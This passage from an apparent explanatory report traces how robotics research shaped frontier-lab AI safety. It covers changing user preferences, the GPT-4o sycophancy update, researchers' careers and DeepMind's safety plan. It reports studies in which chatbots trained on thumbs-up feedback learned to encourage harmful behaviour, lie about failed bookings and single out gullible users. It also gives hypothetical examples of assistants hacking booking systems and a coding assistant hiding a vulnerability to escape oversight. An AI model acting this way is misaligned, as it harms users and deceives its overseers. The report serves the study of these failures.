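### Whose preferences count

The penalty relies on a judgment that people's original or undisturbed preferences deserve some weight. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, asked whether any such choice could be right in general. Unlike an assistance game, their model, a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, lets the person's aims, θ, change at every step, partly in response to the machine's actions. The total reward is then

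total = sum over steps of R_θ(what happens at that step)

and someone has to decide which θ to use.

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first, Bob doesn't want to see them and rates the experience at −100, but seeing them turns him into a believer who rates it at +100. Suppose the system chooses three times whether to show them, and showing nothing is always worth 0.

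| Whose judgment counts | Show every time | Never show | System's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 | Show |
| Bob at the start | −300 | 0 | Don't show |
| Bob at the end | 300 | 0 | Show |
| Every possible Bob | −300 or 300 | 0 | Don't show |

Recommender systems resemble the first row because they count each click as it happens. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to the third row because people judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them. Under the third row's rule, the system would convert Bob even if it had only one choice.

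Relying on Bob's initial judgment doesn't solve the problem if he is already a believer when the system first learns what he wants. The system will then keep him one, and will pull him back if he begins to have doubts. Serving someone's original preferences can also lead a machine to change that person for the worse. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it would make him miserable. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet and hates being one.

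The researchers proposed the rule in the last row themselves. It lets the system influence a person only if no possible version of that person would judge the result worse than if the system had done nothing. This is safe, but in some cases, including Bob's, it permits only inaction. The other rules the group proposed also had flaws. One relies on how people would have changed without the system, so it doesn't help them change in better ways than that. Another treats a single set of preferences as correct, so someone has to choose that set.

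Making the system short-sighted helps only in some cases. Judged moment by moment, converting Bob scores -100 at first and then 100 a step, so the total is positive only if the system plans at least three steps ahead. But clickbait earns reward immediately and loses the user's trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it.

The numbers don't show whether a change in preferences is good. Bob's figures could equally describe a child who dreads piano lessons and grows to love them. Carroll's group compared eight objectives and found faults in all of them, but did not prove that no better one exists. They point out that people help each other acceptably without a theory of this kind. Still, their comparison shows that assuming fixed preferences does not avoid the question, because every training method already gives some version of the person the final say.

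### Chatbots trained on thumbs up

Companies can also train a chatbot on ratings from its own users, which cost nothing to collect. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a chatbot might learn from this. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their tests. Other language models played the users and produced the ratings. After each batch of conversations, the researchers trained the model to make replies with a thumbs up more likely and those with a thumbs down less likely, then repeated the process.

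The conversations came from about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds:

- **Therapy.** Users wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs, and some liked to hear encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- **Booking.** The booking tool failed, but users could not see the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk people out of the trip.
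- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead.
- **Politics.** Users revealed their opinions in their questions. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion.

These habits appeared within a few rounds of training. At first every simulated user was *gameable*, meaning that harmful behaviour by the chatbot could win their approval. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value honest advice, so the researchers reduced the share of gameable users. Even when only 2 per cent were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from details of their background and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them.

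A small calculation shows why. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users give +1 for encouragement and −1 for honest advice, and the other 980 do the reverse. A chatbot that is honest with everyone scores 980 − 20 = 960, and one that encourages everyone scores −960. A chatbot that tells the two groups apart scores 1,000. That is only 40 points more than honesty scores, but training still rewards the difference. An inspector who read 100 conversations at random would find only about two harmful ones.

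The manipulative models often scored about the same as the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language. When 2 per cent of users were gameable, there was no difference in scores. When the researchers mixed in ordinary safety training, even as three-quarters of the data, the therapy chatbot did better on the benchmarks but remained harmful.

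They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead steered people away from making them, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. This behavior is harder to detect than lying and closer to how the car influenced other drivers.

When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning, the text nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They warn that this text may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Training also produced harmful behaviour in larger models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

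All the users were simulated, and the researchers acknowledge that the advice task was unrealistic because these users had a good experience after making the harmful choice. The experiment cannot show how common such behaviour would be in a commercial chatbot. Its most important result depends less on realism, since it requires only that a few people reward bad advice and that something in the conversation distinguishes them from other users.

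### Rating advice after the consequences

Fernández Fisac's group at Princeton looked for a remedy in the timing of the rating. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that someone who has just received advice can rate only what they expect to happen, and the chatbot has influenced that expectation. They call this expectation-based value *foresight* and propose replacing it with *hindsight*:

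foresight value = average benefit over the outcomes the person expects

hindsight value = average benefit over the outcomes a separate model predicts

In their main test, a chatbot helps people shop. Buying a product that lacks a feature the customer needs scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when an $800 television would have done scores 0.8.

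Suppose a customer needs 8K resolution and the $1,000 television doesn't have it. If the chatbot claims it does, and the customer is 90 per cent convinced, the customer expects a score of 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.62 and gives a good rating. An honest answer leads to no purchase and a score of 0, so training on foresight favours the lie. In hindsight the lie scores −1, so training on hindsight favours honesty.

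Making thousands of real people live with bad purchases would be slow and unethical, so the group simulated the consequences. One language model played the customer. It made a decision, was given the simulated outcome showing whether the product was suitable, and then compared the service of two chatbots. The simulation had no access to what the chatbot had said, so although the simulation could be wrong, the chatbot could not improve its rating by misleading it.

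The researchers then recruited 200 people online. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings and half used one trained on hindsight. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy something, and again after the buyers learned whether their purchase met their needs.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
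| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

People could not tell the two chatbots apart at the time. On average, they would have been better off buying nothing than following the one trained on immediate ratings. Training on hindsight also helped on tests unrelated to shopping. On one measure of avoiding false statements, the original model scored 0.44, the model trained on immediate ratings 0.43 and the one trained on hindsight 0.50.

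This is the strongest evidence in this line of work that a remedy can help real people, but shopping is an easy case because a customer quickly finds out whether a television has 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues expect advice with long chains of consequences to need more elaborate simulations. Their method also assumes that a person's preferences don't change. It removes the reward for giving someone false expectations, but Bob the believer would still be satisfied in hindsight.

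### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, five months after the experiments on user feedback appeared, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more eager to please. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to reverse the update on 28 April.

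The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as writing that the changes had weakened its main reward signal. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is the same general idea as rating advice in hindsight.

The episode fits the Berkeley group's warning but is not a clean test of it. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and believed that several changes together "may have played a part" (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI described a general tendency to please, which people noticed within days. The experiments suggest that manipulation of only a small minority of users would have been harder to catch. Carroll later joined OpenAI.

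### Observable braking and hidden beliefs

The car, the recommender and the chatbot all do better by changing what people do, but a car's influence is much easier to check. The driver's speed shows within seconds whether they have braked. If the car's prediction was wrong, it can plan again, and researchers can compare the driver's speed with and without the manoeuvre. A changed belief may leave no such trace. In the shopping study, the immediate ratings were almost identical, and the researchers could tell good advice from bad only because they had the full list of product features. Preferences are even harder to check. Carroll and colleagues used simulated users in 2022 because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly.

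The influence also arises differently. Sadigh's group wrote a model of the driver's response into the planner, where an engineer can inspect it. The chatbot learned by trial and error to look for gullible users, without being given a model of them or told to find them. Williams and colleagues discovered this only because they had decided in advance which simulated users were gameable, and a company doesn't have such labels for its real users.

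Roboticists have begun to apply the warning to their own robots. *Influence-Aware Safety for Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), a doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon, starts by noting that recommender systems have sometimes encouraged polarisation and conspiracy theories. It then studies how to keep a robot's influence on people from leading to physical harm.

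## Where the people went

Micah Carroll went from studying cooperative cooking games to a safety job at OpenAI. Other researchers from these labs became professors, and many took jobs in robotics, finance or software. Anca Dragan, who founded an HRI lab and changed jobs in mid-career, has risen further in frontier-lab safety than any of the labs' graduates.

### Dragan's move to Google DeepMind

In the December talk *Optimized Misalignment*, Dragan (2023) announced a leave from Berkeley, after eight years as a professor, to become director for AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The job covered current generative models and their successors, and included building a larger safety group in the San Francisco Bay Area. Dragan said AI had become more capable, so it was time to work on alignment in industry as well. Hadfield-Menell and Fernández Fisac were in the audience.

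Dragan told them that the Berkeley work had approached alignment through robotics because robots needed to be aligned, which was "an excuse to do alignment in the near term". Alignment does not seem to have been the aim from the start, though. Later in the talk, Dragan said that objectives were not a worry early in Dragan's career, because robots could not even pick things up without hitting something. The concern came at Berkeley, around the time DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, when machines were clearly getting better at pursuing whatever objective they had.

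In *What to optimize for*, a conference talk in July 2025, Dragan traced the idea slightly further back. She said it began in graduate school as an intuition that choosing an objective is harder than optimising one, and became a central pursuit at Berkeley. In both accounts, the "excuse" applies to the Berkeley years but not to the doctorate. Both are also recollections, and the 2023 talk simplifies the history in at least one place, where it describes Sadigh's work on comparisons as what later became known as RLHF. An interview from January 2017 is better evidence because it dates from the time, and in it Dragan was already saying that an agent should be uncertain about its objective.

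That concern did not depend on expecting human-level AI soon. In an undated profile for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, Dragan was "highly skeptical" that current progress would lead to general AI any time soon. The profile lists only Berkeley as Dragan's employer, so it probably predates the move. Dragan worried that even capable but narrow tools could have side effects that would be catastrophic for society. The research interests Dragan listed as relevant included learning preferences from biased people and building assistants that empower people without having to infer their intentions.

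By 2024 Dragan was running a sizeable organisation. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, describe three parts of it:

- **AGI Safety and Alignment** works on technical approaches to existential risk. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.
- **Gemini Safety** handles safety training for the current Gemini models.
- **Voices of All in Alignment** works on alignment methods that allow for different values and viewpoints.

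Through Gemini Safety, Dragan was responsible for one part of Gemini's post-training, the stage in which developers shape the behaviour of a model that has already learned to predict text. In the 2025 talk, Dragan counted improving Gemini's rewards and metrics as part of the work.

In the summer of 2026, Google concentrated its AI leadership in Mountain View, and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, moved to a strategic role as chairman, according to the Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). Later in August, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and closer to its lobbying and public policy staff. Some employees feared that the team would become less independent and less able to identify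 risks in new models.

Readers could easily mistake the headline for a report about Dragan's organisation. Dragan spoke in 2023 of collaborating with the responsibility staff, and Shah and colleagues also described them as a separate group in 2024. In September 2026 the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI, listed one by Shah and Dragan on keeping AI reasoning readable. This suggests that Dragan was still working with DeepMind's safety researchers then, but it does not show whether Dragan's title had changed.

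### Safety posts and other posts

The table covers graduates and doctoral students from the Berkeley and Stanford groups who went to companies or evaluators.

| Person | Training | Later employer | Safety post? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rohin Shah | Berkeley, 2014–2020 | Google DeepMind | Yes |
| Micah Carroll | Berkeley, on leave from doctorate | OpenAI | Yes |
| Lawrence Chan | Berkeley, under Dragan and Russell | METR | Yes |
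| Minae Kwon | Stanford, 2018–2023 | Anthropic | Not known |
| Andy Shih | Stanford, 2019–2024 | Anthropic | Not known |
| Smitha Milli | Berkeley, 2017–2022 | Meta | Related research |

Shah holds the most senior of these posts. He began his doctorate in program synthesis, getting software to write programs. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, he joined the centre in his fourth year, after becoming convinced that building safe AI was important. He also started a weekly newsletter on alignment research. In a podcast interview recorded in December 2025, the host Robert Wiblin introduced him as head of AGI Safety and Alignment at DeepMind and a safety researcher since 2017. Shah co-wrote several papers with Dragan, including the Overcooked study, but he did not start in robotics, and his concern about AI did not come from it.

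Shah told Wiblin that DeepMind had an AGI safety team well before he arrived. Berkeley supplied two people, Shah and Dragan, who took over leading work the company had already decided to do.

Carroll's research before OpenAI connects more directly to his work there. In December 2025 he was on OpenAI's safety team, according to *Micah Carroll*, a mentor profile from MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers. He was then on leave from his Berkeley doctorate, where he had studied manipulation by chatbots and recommender systems. His interests at OpenAI were deception by AI, oversight of systems too capable for people to check unaided, and whether people can monitor what a model is doing. His doctoral work probably helped, since deception and manipulation are closely related.

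Chan relied less on robotics for his route into AI safety. Since January 2023 he has evaluated large language models at METR, a safety nonprofit then known as ARC Evals. Before that, he studied the internal workings of neural networks and trained them on deliberately difficult examples at Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. As an undergraduate he had applied machine learning to forecasting with the psychologist Philip Tetlock. He wrote about human irrationality with Dragan, but neither of his safety jobs required much knowledge of human-robot interaction.

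Kwon and Shih both went to Anthropic after leaving Sadigh's lab. Stanford ILIAD's *People* page lists their employer but not their roles. Anthropic employs many people to make its models more capable, so a degree from an HRI lab is not enough to show that someone there is on a safety team.

Milli is harder to classify. They work in a Meta research group on AI and society, where they evaluate systems that both influence people and learn from them, such as the algorithm that ranks posts on Twitter. They also design objectives meant to make such systems more beneficial. This work continues their Berkeley research on inferring what people want, but it differs from trying to prevent a powerful model from escaping control.

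### The professors

Five more researchers from this group became professors: Hadfield-Menell and Andreea Bobu at MIT, Sadigh at Stanford, Fernández Fisac at Princeton and Bajcsy at Carnegie Mellon. In the 2023 talk, Dragan said that former students were running their own alignment groups and that Hadfield-Menell and Fernández Fisac were present.

Hadfield-Menell came to Berkeley with a master's degree from MIT, where he had worked with the robot-planning researchers Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez. According to his biography at the centre, his research turned towards AI safety after he reached Berkeley. Fernández Fisac worked at the self-driving company Waymo between Berkeley and Princeton. He hoped that designing safe robots in the short term would provide insights into longer-term AI safety.

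A professor can send far more people into a field than any one graduate can, so it matters what these professors' students work on. Stanford ILIAD describes the interests of 12 current doctoral students, four of whom Sadigh supervises jointly with Chelsea Finn. Most work on robot learning or manipulation. One studies how robots can help people learn skills, and another studies collaboration between people and AI. None of the 12 descriptions mentions AI safety or alignment, though they are short and leave a lot out.

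### Counting whole cohorts

A list of people who are well known in alignment will always make the route from robotics look busy, because nobody puts the others on the list. Counting everyone who left a lab avoids this. In August 2026 Stanford ILIAD listed 13 former doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers with their next employers:

- **Frontier labs:** four, of whom two went to Anthropic and two to Google DeepMind.
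- **Universities:** three, who took professorships at the University of Southern California, UCLA and Virginia Tech.
- **Robotics:** three, who went to Figure AI, Walden Robotics and the Toyota Research Institute.
- **Finance:** two.
- **Software:** one, who joined the maker of the AI coding tool Cursor.

None of the 13 is known to have a safety job. Even the two who joined DeepMind may still be working on robots, since it has a robotics programme. Joey Hejna, who joined Cursor, had led the work on learning multi-step behaviour from comparisons without a reward model, a method that matters to alignment researchers but is also useful for building products.

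The lab also listed 22 former master's students, undergraduates, interns and visitors. Thirteen of them went on to doctorates, including two at Berkeley, and one went to DeepMind.

Bajcsy's Intent Lab at CMU is too young to have many graduates. It lists two doctoral graduates, both from 2025, and both went into autonomous driving. Ran Tian joined NVIDIA's autonomous driving research group after writing a thesis on safe and aligned "embodied" AI, meaning AI that controls a body such as a robot's. Ravi Pandya led the work on ReGuard, the safety filter for language models. That kind of research might lead to a frontier-lab safety team, but he went back to vehicles, joining the self-driving company Nuro.

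For Berkeley, the nearest equivalent is the alumni list of the Center for Human-Compatible AI. It includes students of Russell and other faculty who never worked on robots, and omits some of Dragan's students, including Bajcsy. Excluding undergraduates, engineers and administrators, the list contains 15 former doctoral students and three former postdoctoral researchers or fellows.

| Destination | Stanford lab | Berkeley centre |
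|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | 4 | 5 |
| AI safety nonprofit | 0 | 5 |
| Professorship | 3 | 5 |
| Robotics or self-driving | 3 | 1 |
| Finance | 2 | 0 |
| Other company | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | **13** | **18** |

The Stanford figures are for each person's first job after the lab, and the Berkeley figures are for the most recent job listed. Some Berkeley entries are out of date. Dragan's doesn't include DeepMind, and Sadigh is listed as an assistant professor, although Stanford now lists her as an associate professor. Erdem Bıyık is in both columns because he did his doctorate at Stanford and then spent a year at Berkeley.

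Similar shares of the two groups went to a frontier lab, 31 per cent from Stanford and 28 per cent from Berkeley. But eight of the 18 from Berkeley, or 44 per cent, went to a safety nonprofit or to a frontier-lab team with safety or alignment in its remit, while the Stanford share would be 31 per cent even if all four of its recruits to frontier labs did safety work. The groups are small, so a few different decisions would change the percentages a good deal.

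### What drew people into safety work

Of the possible explanations, training in an HRI lab gives robotics the most credit, and Hadfield-Menell's career is the best evidence for it. He had a background in robot planning, and his interests changed while he was working with Dragan, Abbeel and Russell. He began his doctorate three years before the centre opened, so he did not come to Berkeley to join it. But Russell was one of his supervisors, so it is impossible to tell how much of the change was due to the robotics lab. Carroll's career also fits, since one line of research led him from studying cooks that collide in a simulated kitchen to studying chatbots that manipulate users.

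The training does not seem to be enough by itself, though, because it did not have a similar effect at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Sadigh's students learned the same model of human choice and many of the same methods for inferring rewards, but most of those with known jobs are in robotics, universities or finance. The training seems to prepare people for alignment research if they already want to do it.

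Some people wanted to work on AI safety before they arrived. Shah changed both his subject and his research group after deciding that safety mattered. Steven Wang, a research engineer at the centre from 2018 to 2021, is a more telling example because he had already done HRI research in the strict sense. As an undergraduate, he worked with Dragan and Fernández Fisac on predicting how people will move. But according to his biography, his interest in AI safety came from the career guide of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on how to do good with their working lives.

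Dragan founded an HRI lab before she worried much about objectives, and she was sceptical about general AI, so selection does not explain her case. Selection also does not require strong beliefs about catastrophe. Shah told Wiblin that he finds catastrophic misalignment plausible enough to justify a lot of work, but that no argument has persuaded him to expect it by default.

Judging by the alumni list, belonging to the centre is a better guide to who took a safety job than having worked with Dragan. Of the centre's eight alumni in safety posts, only Chan has a biography that names Dragan as a supervisor, though Shah and Vael Gates also worked with Dragan. Gates, a cognitive scientist, went to the safety nonprofit FAR AI. The others include two students of Russell: Sam Toyer, who joined OpenAI's model safety team, and Daniel Filan, who became a research manager at MATS. Of the four alumni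 whose biographies name Dragan as a supervisor or mentor, three became professors and one went to METR.

Selection could still explain this. The centre exists to work on AI safety, so people who already cared about the subject had a reason to apply, and it may have changed few minds. But it gave them colleagues and contacts. Its alumni went on to run some of the organisations where later graduates found work. Adam Gleave founded FAR AI, and Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety. FAR AI also published the talk in which Dragan announced the move to DeepMind and invited listeners who wanted to work on alignment to get in touch.

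Funders concerned about AI risk paid for some of this. Besides the centre's founding grant, Open Philanthropy funded Milli's postdoctoral work, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity, employs Russell's assistant. Such funding makes it easier to stay in the field but doesn't oblige anyone to. For example, Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety helped pay for the research Hejna led at Stanford, but Hejna's next job was at Cursor.

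Ordinary demand for people with doctorates in machine learning explains much of the rest. Four Stanford alumni left for frontier labs between 2023 and 2026, when these companies were competing hard for researchers. The three who left earlier went to universities and finance. Trading firms hired two of the alumni for skills unrelated to robots, and frontier labs would probably have hired some of the others whatever their views on safety.

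Safety teams were growing as well. Shah and colleagues reported that DeepMind's AGI safety team grew by 39 per cent in 2023 and by another 37 per cent in 2024 before their update. At those rates, a team of 100 would have added about 90 people in less than two years, far more than a few HRI labs could have supplied. The team also had links to new researchers through MATS, where seven of its members had mentored newcomers on subjects such as interpreting a model's internal workings and steering its behaviour.

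The skills in demand have since moved further from what an HRI lab teaches. Shah told Wiblin that his team mostly knows what to do and that the hard part is getting it into Gemini without damaging something else. He was looking for more people who would "do the obvious thing and land it". The work called for more software engineering, relative to machine-learning research, than it had a year or two earlier. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) likewise describes a greater focus on getting safety work into production. A doctorate spent running small, careful human-robot studies is useful preparation for some of this work, but so are many other doctorates.

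Zico Kolter, who comes from outside HRI, has one of the most powerful posts held by an academic in frontier-lab safety. He directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon, where Dragan trained and Bajcsy now works. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, reports that Kolter chairs a four-person committee with the authority to halt releases of OpenAI's models. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, regulators in California and Delaware made Kolter's oversight a central part of their agreements with the company. Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever used its authority.

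Kolter began studying AI in the early 2000s, when machine learning was a niche subject, and knew OpenAI's founders well enough to attend the company's launch party in 2015. A professor could enter AI safety with a reputation in machine learning and early contact with the right people, without help from robotics. Dragan had both by 2023, as well as eight years of research on what machines should optimise.

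## Which robotics habits reached frontier-lab safety work

A few well-placed people can bring ideas into a company. Shah told 80,000 Hours that Dragan, his manager, had gone from heading safety to co-leading Gemini's post-training. Habits she formed in robotics could therefore affect Gemini as well as research papers. However, researchers did not learn the same habits from all six bodies of research.

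### What the robotics research had in common

| Research | Where the aim comes from | How the machine treats the person | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance games | The person knows it and the robot has to learn it | A partner who earns the same reward | Simulated people, then Minecraft players |
| Inverse reward design | A written reward that may be wrong | A designer who makes random mistakes | Grid worlds, then volunteers tuning rewards |
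| Physical corrections | A first guess, revised after each push | A clumsy teacher with a purpose | Volunteers pushing a real arm |
| Comparisons | Choices between two behaviours | A judge who sometimes errs | Volunteers and paid raters |
| Safety filters | Designers define failure and ignore other aims | A disturbance within set limits | Robots and simulations |
| Influence on people | Designers write it, or users' reactions supply it | Someone who responds to the machine | Volunteers for cars, cooking and shopping, simulated users for most chatbots |

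The first four share three habits. They doubt the objective a designer writes down, treat what people do as evidence of what they want, and use an explicit model of the person, usually a Boltzmann-rational one. The research on influence also studied how a machine's behaviour affects people and so changes the evidence it later learns from. Most of these groups also tested their methods on real people. Worst-case guarantees are found mainly in the work on safety filters.

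The main disagreement is between labs that infer what people want and labs that bound what can go wrong. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, illustrates the difference with a robot that is told to clean a room and finds an elaborate house of cards. Suppose clearing it away is worth 1 if the person wants it gone and −20 if not, and the robot is 97% confident that the person wants it gone. Clearing is worth 0.97 × 1 − 0.03 × 20 = 0.37 on average. If asking first reduces the value by 0.1, it is worth 0.97 − 0.1 = 0.87, so the robot asks. A robot that considers only the most likely reading of the order values clearing at 1 and asking at 0.9, so it knocks the cards down.

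A safety filter does not weigh these values. If its designers counted breaking people's handiwork as a failure, it keeps the robot away from the cards whatever the probabilities; otherwise it lets the robot go ahead. Inference can therefore handle wishes that nobody listed, but it needs a good model of the person, whereas a filter needs only limits on what people might do and a definition of failure set in advance. The two approaches overlap. The cautious robot in Lavaland inferred a range of rewards and then planned for the worst of them, and Bajcsy and Fernández Fisac proposed that a chatbot's filter should infer some of its user's needs.

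### What Dragan took from robotics

In the 2024 talk, Dragan traced her interest in people's goals to a doctoral project in which a camera tracked her movements, a robot copied them, and its software tried to work out which object she wanted it to pick up. Later she spent a day a week for six years at the self-driving company Waymo, where it was hard to specify what good driving is. Crossing a double line is illegal in California, she said, but sometimes a car should do it. Her students' work on learning rewards followed from such problems. One student, Shah, studied how a robot could infer from the existence of a house of cards that people care about it.

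Dragan did not think RLHF had solved the problem. She described several ways a model could still learn the wrong reward, most of them from earlier Berkeley work. One is that people approve of results they can't fully see. In her example, a user asks an assistant to book a table at a full restaurant, and the assistant hacks the booking system and replaces another customer's name. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs up. In another example, the assistant talks the user into wanting a different restaurant. Dragan credited Carroll and his collaborators with a related example, in which immediate feedback rewards a chatbot for feeding an addiction. According to *Bay Area Alignment Workshop* (2024), Carroll spoke on manipulation and deception at the same event the next day.

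Dragan also adapted the lava example from inverse reward design to a model trained to make users feel happy. If new science later makes it possible to build glasses that always make the world look rosy, the model may pursue them, because nothing in its training showed that people would object. She admitted that this sounded like science fiction and asked for a better example.

A feature can also be good in small amounts and bad in large ones. Suppose persuasion at level x is worth x − 0.2x², which is 0.8 at level 1 and −10 at level 10. A linear reward model trained only on examples at level 1 learns a weight of 0.8 and predicts a value of 8 at level 10.

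When an audience member asked about this kind of overreach, Dragan answered with a lesson from Berkeley, that models should stay uncertain about the reward function. Evidence that a little persuasion is good should leave a model uncertain about whether a lot of it is good. RLHF instead produces a single estimate, which Dragan said "gets in our way". She added that uncertainty would not help with consistently biased feedback.

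This is the best evidence that a habit moved from robotics to a frontier lab, because the person who moved names both the habit and where she learned it. But she was describing something she thought current training lacked, so her account shows what a head of safety believed in 2024 and isn't evidence that Gemini was trained that way.

Dragan's other talks are consistent with this one. In 2023 she called the Boltzmann-rational model of people "completely wrong" but sometimes useful. She had made little progress after years of trying to build a better one, and she hoped that large models' knowledge of human behaviour would help. In the undated abstract for *Lessons from aligning robots to human preferences*, she proposes applying what robotics learned about reward models to large pretrained models. She blames their failures partly on misread feedback and partly on confounding variables, features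 that happen to correlate with what people want and are easier to learn. According to a summary of her 2025 keynote, she framed biased feedback, gaps in training coverage and unreliable AI judges as problems in inferring a hidden reward.

These are mostly recollections, though the 2017 interview supports them. Such worries also came from outside robotics. Steinhardt and Evans warned that inverse reinforcement learning can go wrong if its model of the person is wrong. They started from the general statistical point that machine learning is good at predicting observable quantities but may still infer hidden ones incorrectly. Shah included their essay in a series on learning human values.

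### From ignorance to indifference

Dragan also described a problem that robotics had not prepared her for. Around 2015, she said, she worried that a robot would not recognize that the house of cards mattered. By 2024, anyone could ask Gemini and probably get the right answer. Her new worry was that a model could correctly identify what people want and still pursue something else, because developers have no reliable way to use that information as the training target.

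Her example was a coding assistant whose developers reward it when colleagues accept and deploy its changes. Some faults are hard for reviewers to spot, so the assistant learns to get changes deployed, whether or not they are what people want. Later its developers let it run experiments without a person checking every change. The assistant can then best pursue its goal by inserting a vulnerability that will let it deploy more code without oversight. A system capable of this would also predict that its developers would object, which gives it a reason to hide the change.

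A system that wrongly believed people wanted endless code changes would have no reason to hide anything, so people would see the changes and could correct it. Dragan said this depends on training models to ask for oversight before consequential decisions. The methods from robotics suit such a system well because it lacks information that people can supply.

An obvious remedy is to ask the model what people want and train on its answer. Dragan thought this promising but premature. One test she described gave a model a plan to make people merely believe they were happy. The model rejected the plan when prompted to explain its answer, but answered yes when prompted for only a yes or no.

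### Google DeepMind's published approach

The company's main statement on method makes a similar distinction. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, divide the risks into four areas:

- **Misuse:** a user gets the system to cause harm.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without realising it.
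- **Structural risks:** harm comes from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and no single one is at fault.

Dragan is the last-named of the paper's 30 authors. The paper focuses on misuse and misalignment and leaves out mistakes, because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, already works well against them. In this sense, a robot makes a mistake when it crosses lava because nobody told it about lava, or knocks down a house of cards because it took an order literally. The boundary between mistakes and misalignment is not sharp, since the paper uses "knowingly" broadly enough to include an "instinctive" bias that a model picked up in training. Even so, much of the robotics research addressed a kind of failure that the company's plan for preventing severe harm sets aside.

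In the plan, Shah and colleagues also give up some of the control engineers' ambition. They write that some approaches could offer stronger theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time. They consider it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030, so they prefer methods that developers can quickly add to their existing training process. They also assume that capabilities will grow without sudden jumps as computing power and research effort increase, so researchers would be able to test methods on each generation of models and correct those methods for the next.

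The paper proposes two defences against misalignment. Developers first try to train a model with the right aims, partly by using AI systems to help people judge answers too difficult to judge unaided. In case that fails, they also treat the model as an untrusted insider, restricting its access and using other software to monitor it.

This second line looks much like a safety filter, which also monitors a controller whose aims are unknown. But Shah and colleagues say they took their inspiration from computer security, and a monitor for an untrusted insider has to work even if the model is trying to get past it. The controllers in the Princeton and Carnegie Mellon experiments were clumsy or badly trained, but none was trying to evade the filter. The paper does mention "shields" that verify the safety of an AI system's actions, which are closer to the robotics filters, and lists them among the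 remedies for mistakes.

In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, a shorter public account, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) add that a monitor should detect when it can't determine whether an action is safe, and then reject the action or flag it for review. Bajcsy's lab built a filter on the same principle, and the Lavaland robot avoided terrain whose value it could not determine. But machine learning has long had classifiers that give no answer when they are uncertain, so the principle need not have come from robotics. The monitor's uncertainty also differs from that in an assistance game, because it concerns whether an action is dangerous rather than what a person wants.

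In the same account, Dragan and colleagues warn of an assistant that is asked to buy cinema tickets and hacks into the ticketing system to get seats that other people have already taken. This example is almost the same as the restaurant one in Dragan's talk six months earlier, which resembles the booking task in the Berkeley chatbot experiments. It is probably the clearest trace of the university work in a company document. But it appears alongside DeepMind's own earlier examples of specification gaming, another name for reward hacking, so the company did not need Berkeley to alert it to the problem.

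They also recommend that a person approve consequential actions, which they describe as a lesson from AI agent safety. Google DeepMind has a safety programme for physical robots. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes layers of semantic, physical and operational safeguards for robots that Gemini controls, and compares them to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. Safety engineers in many industries use the same comparison.

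### Shah's case for ordinary methods

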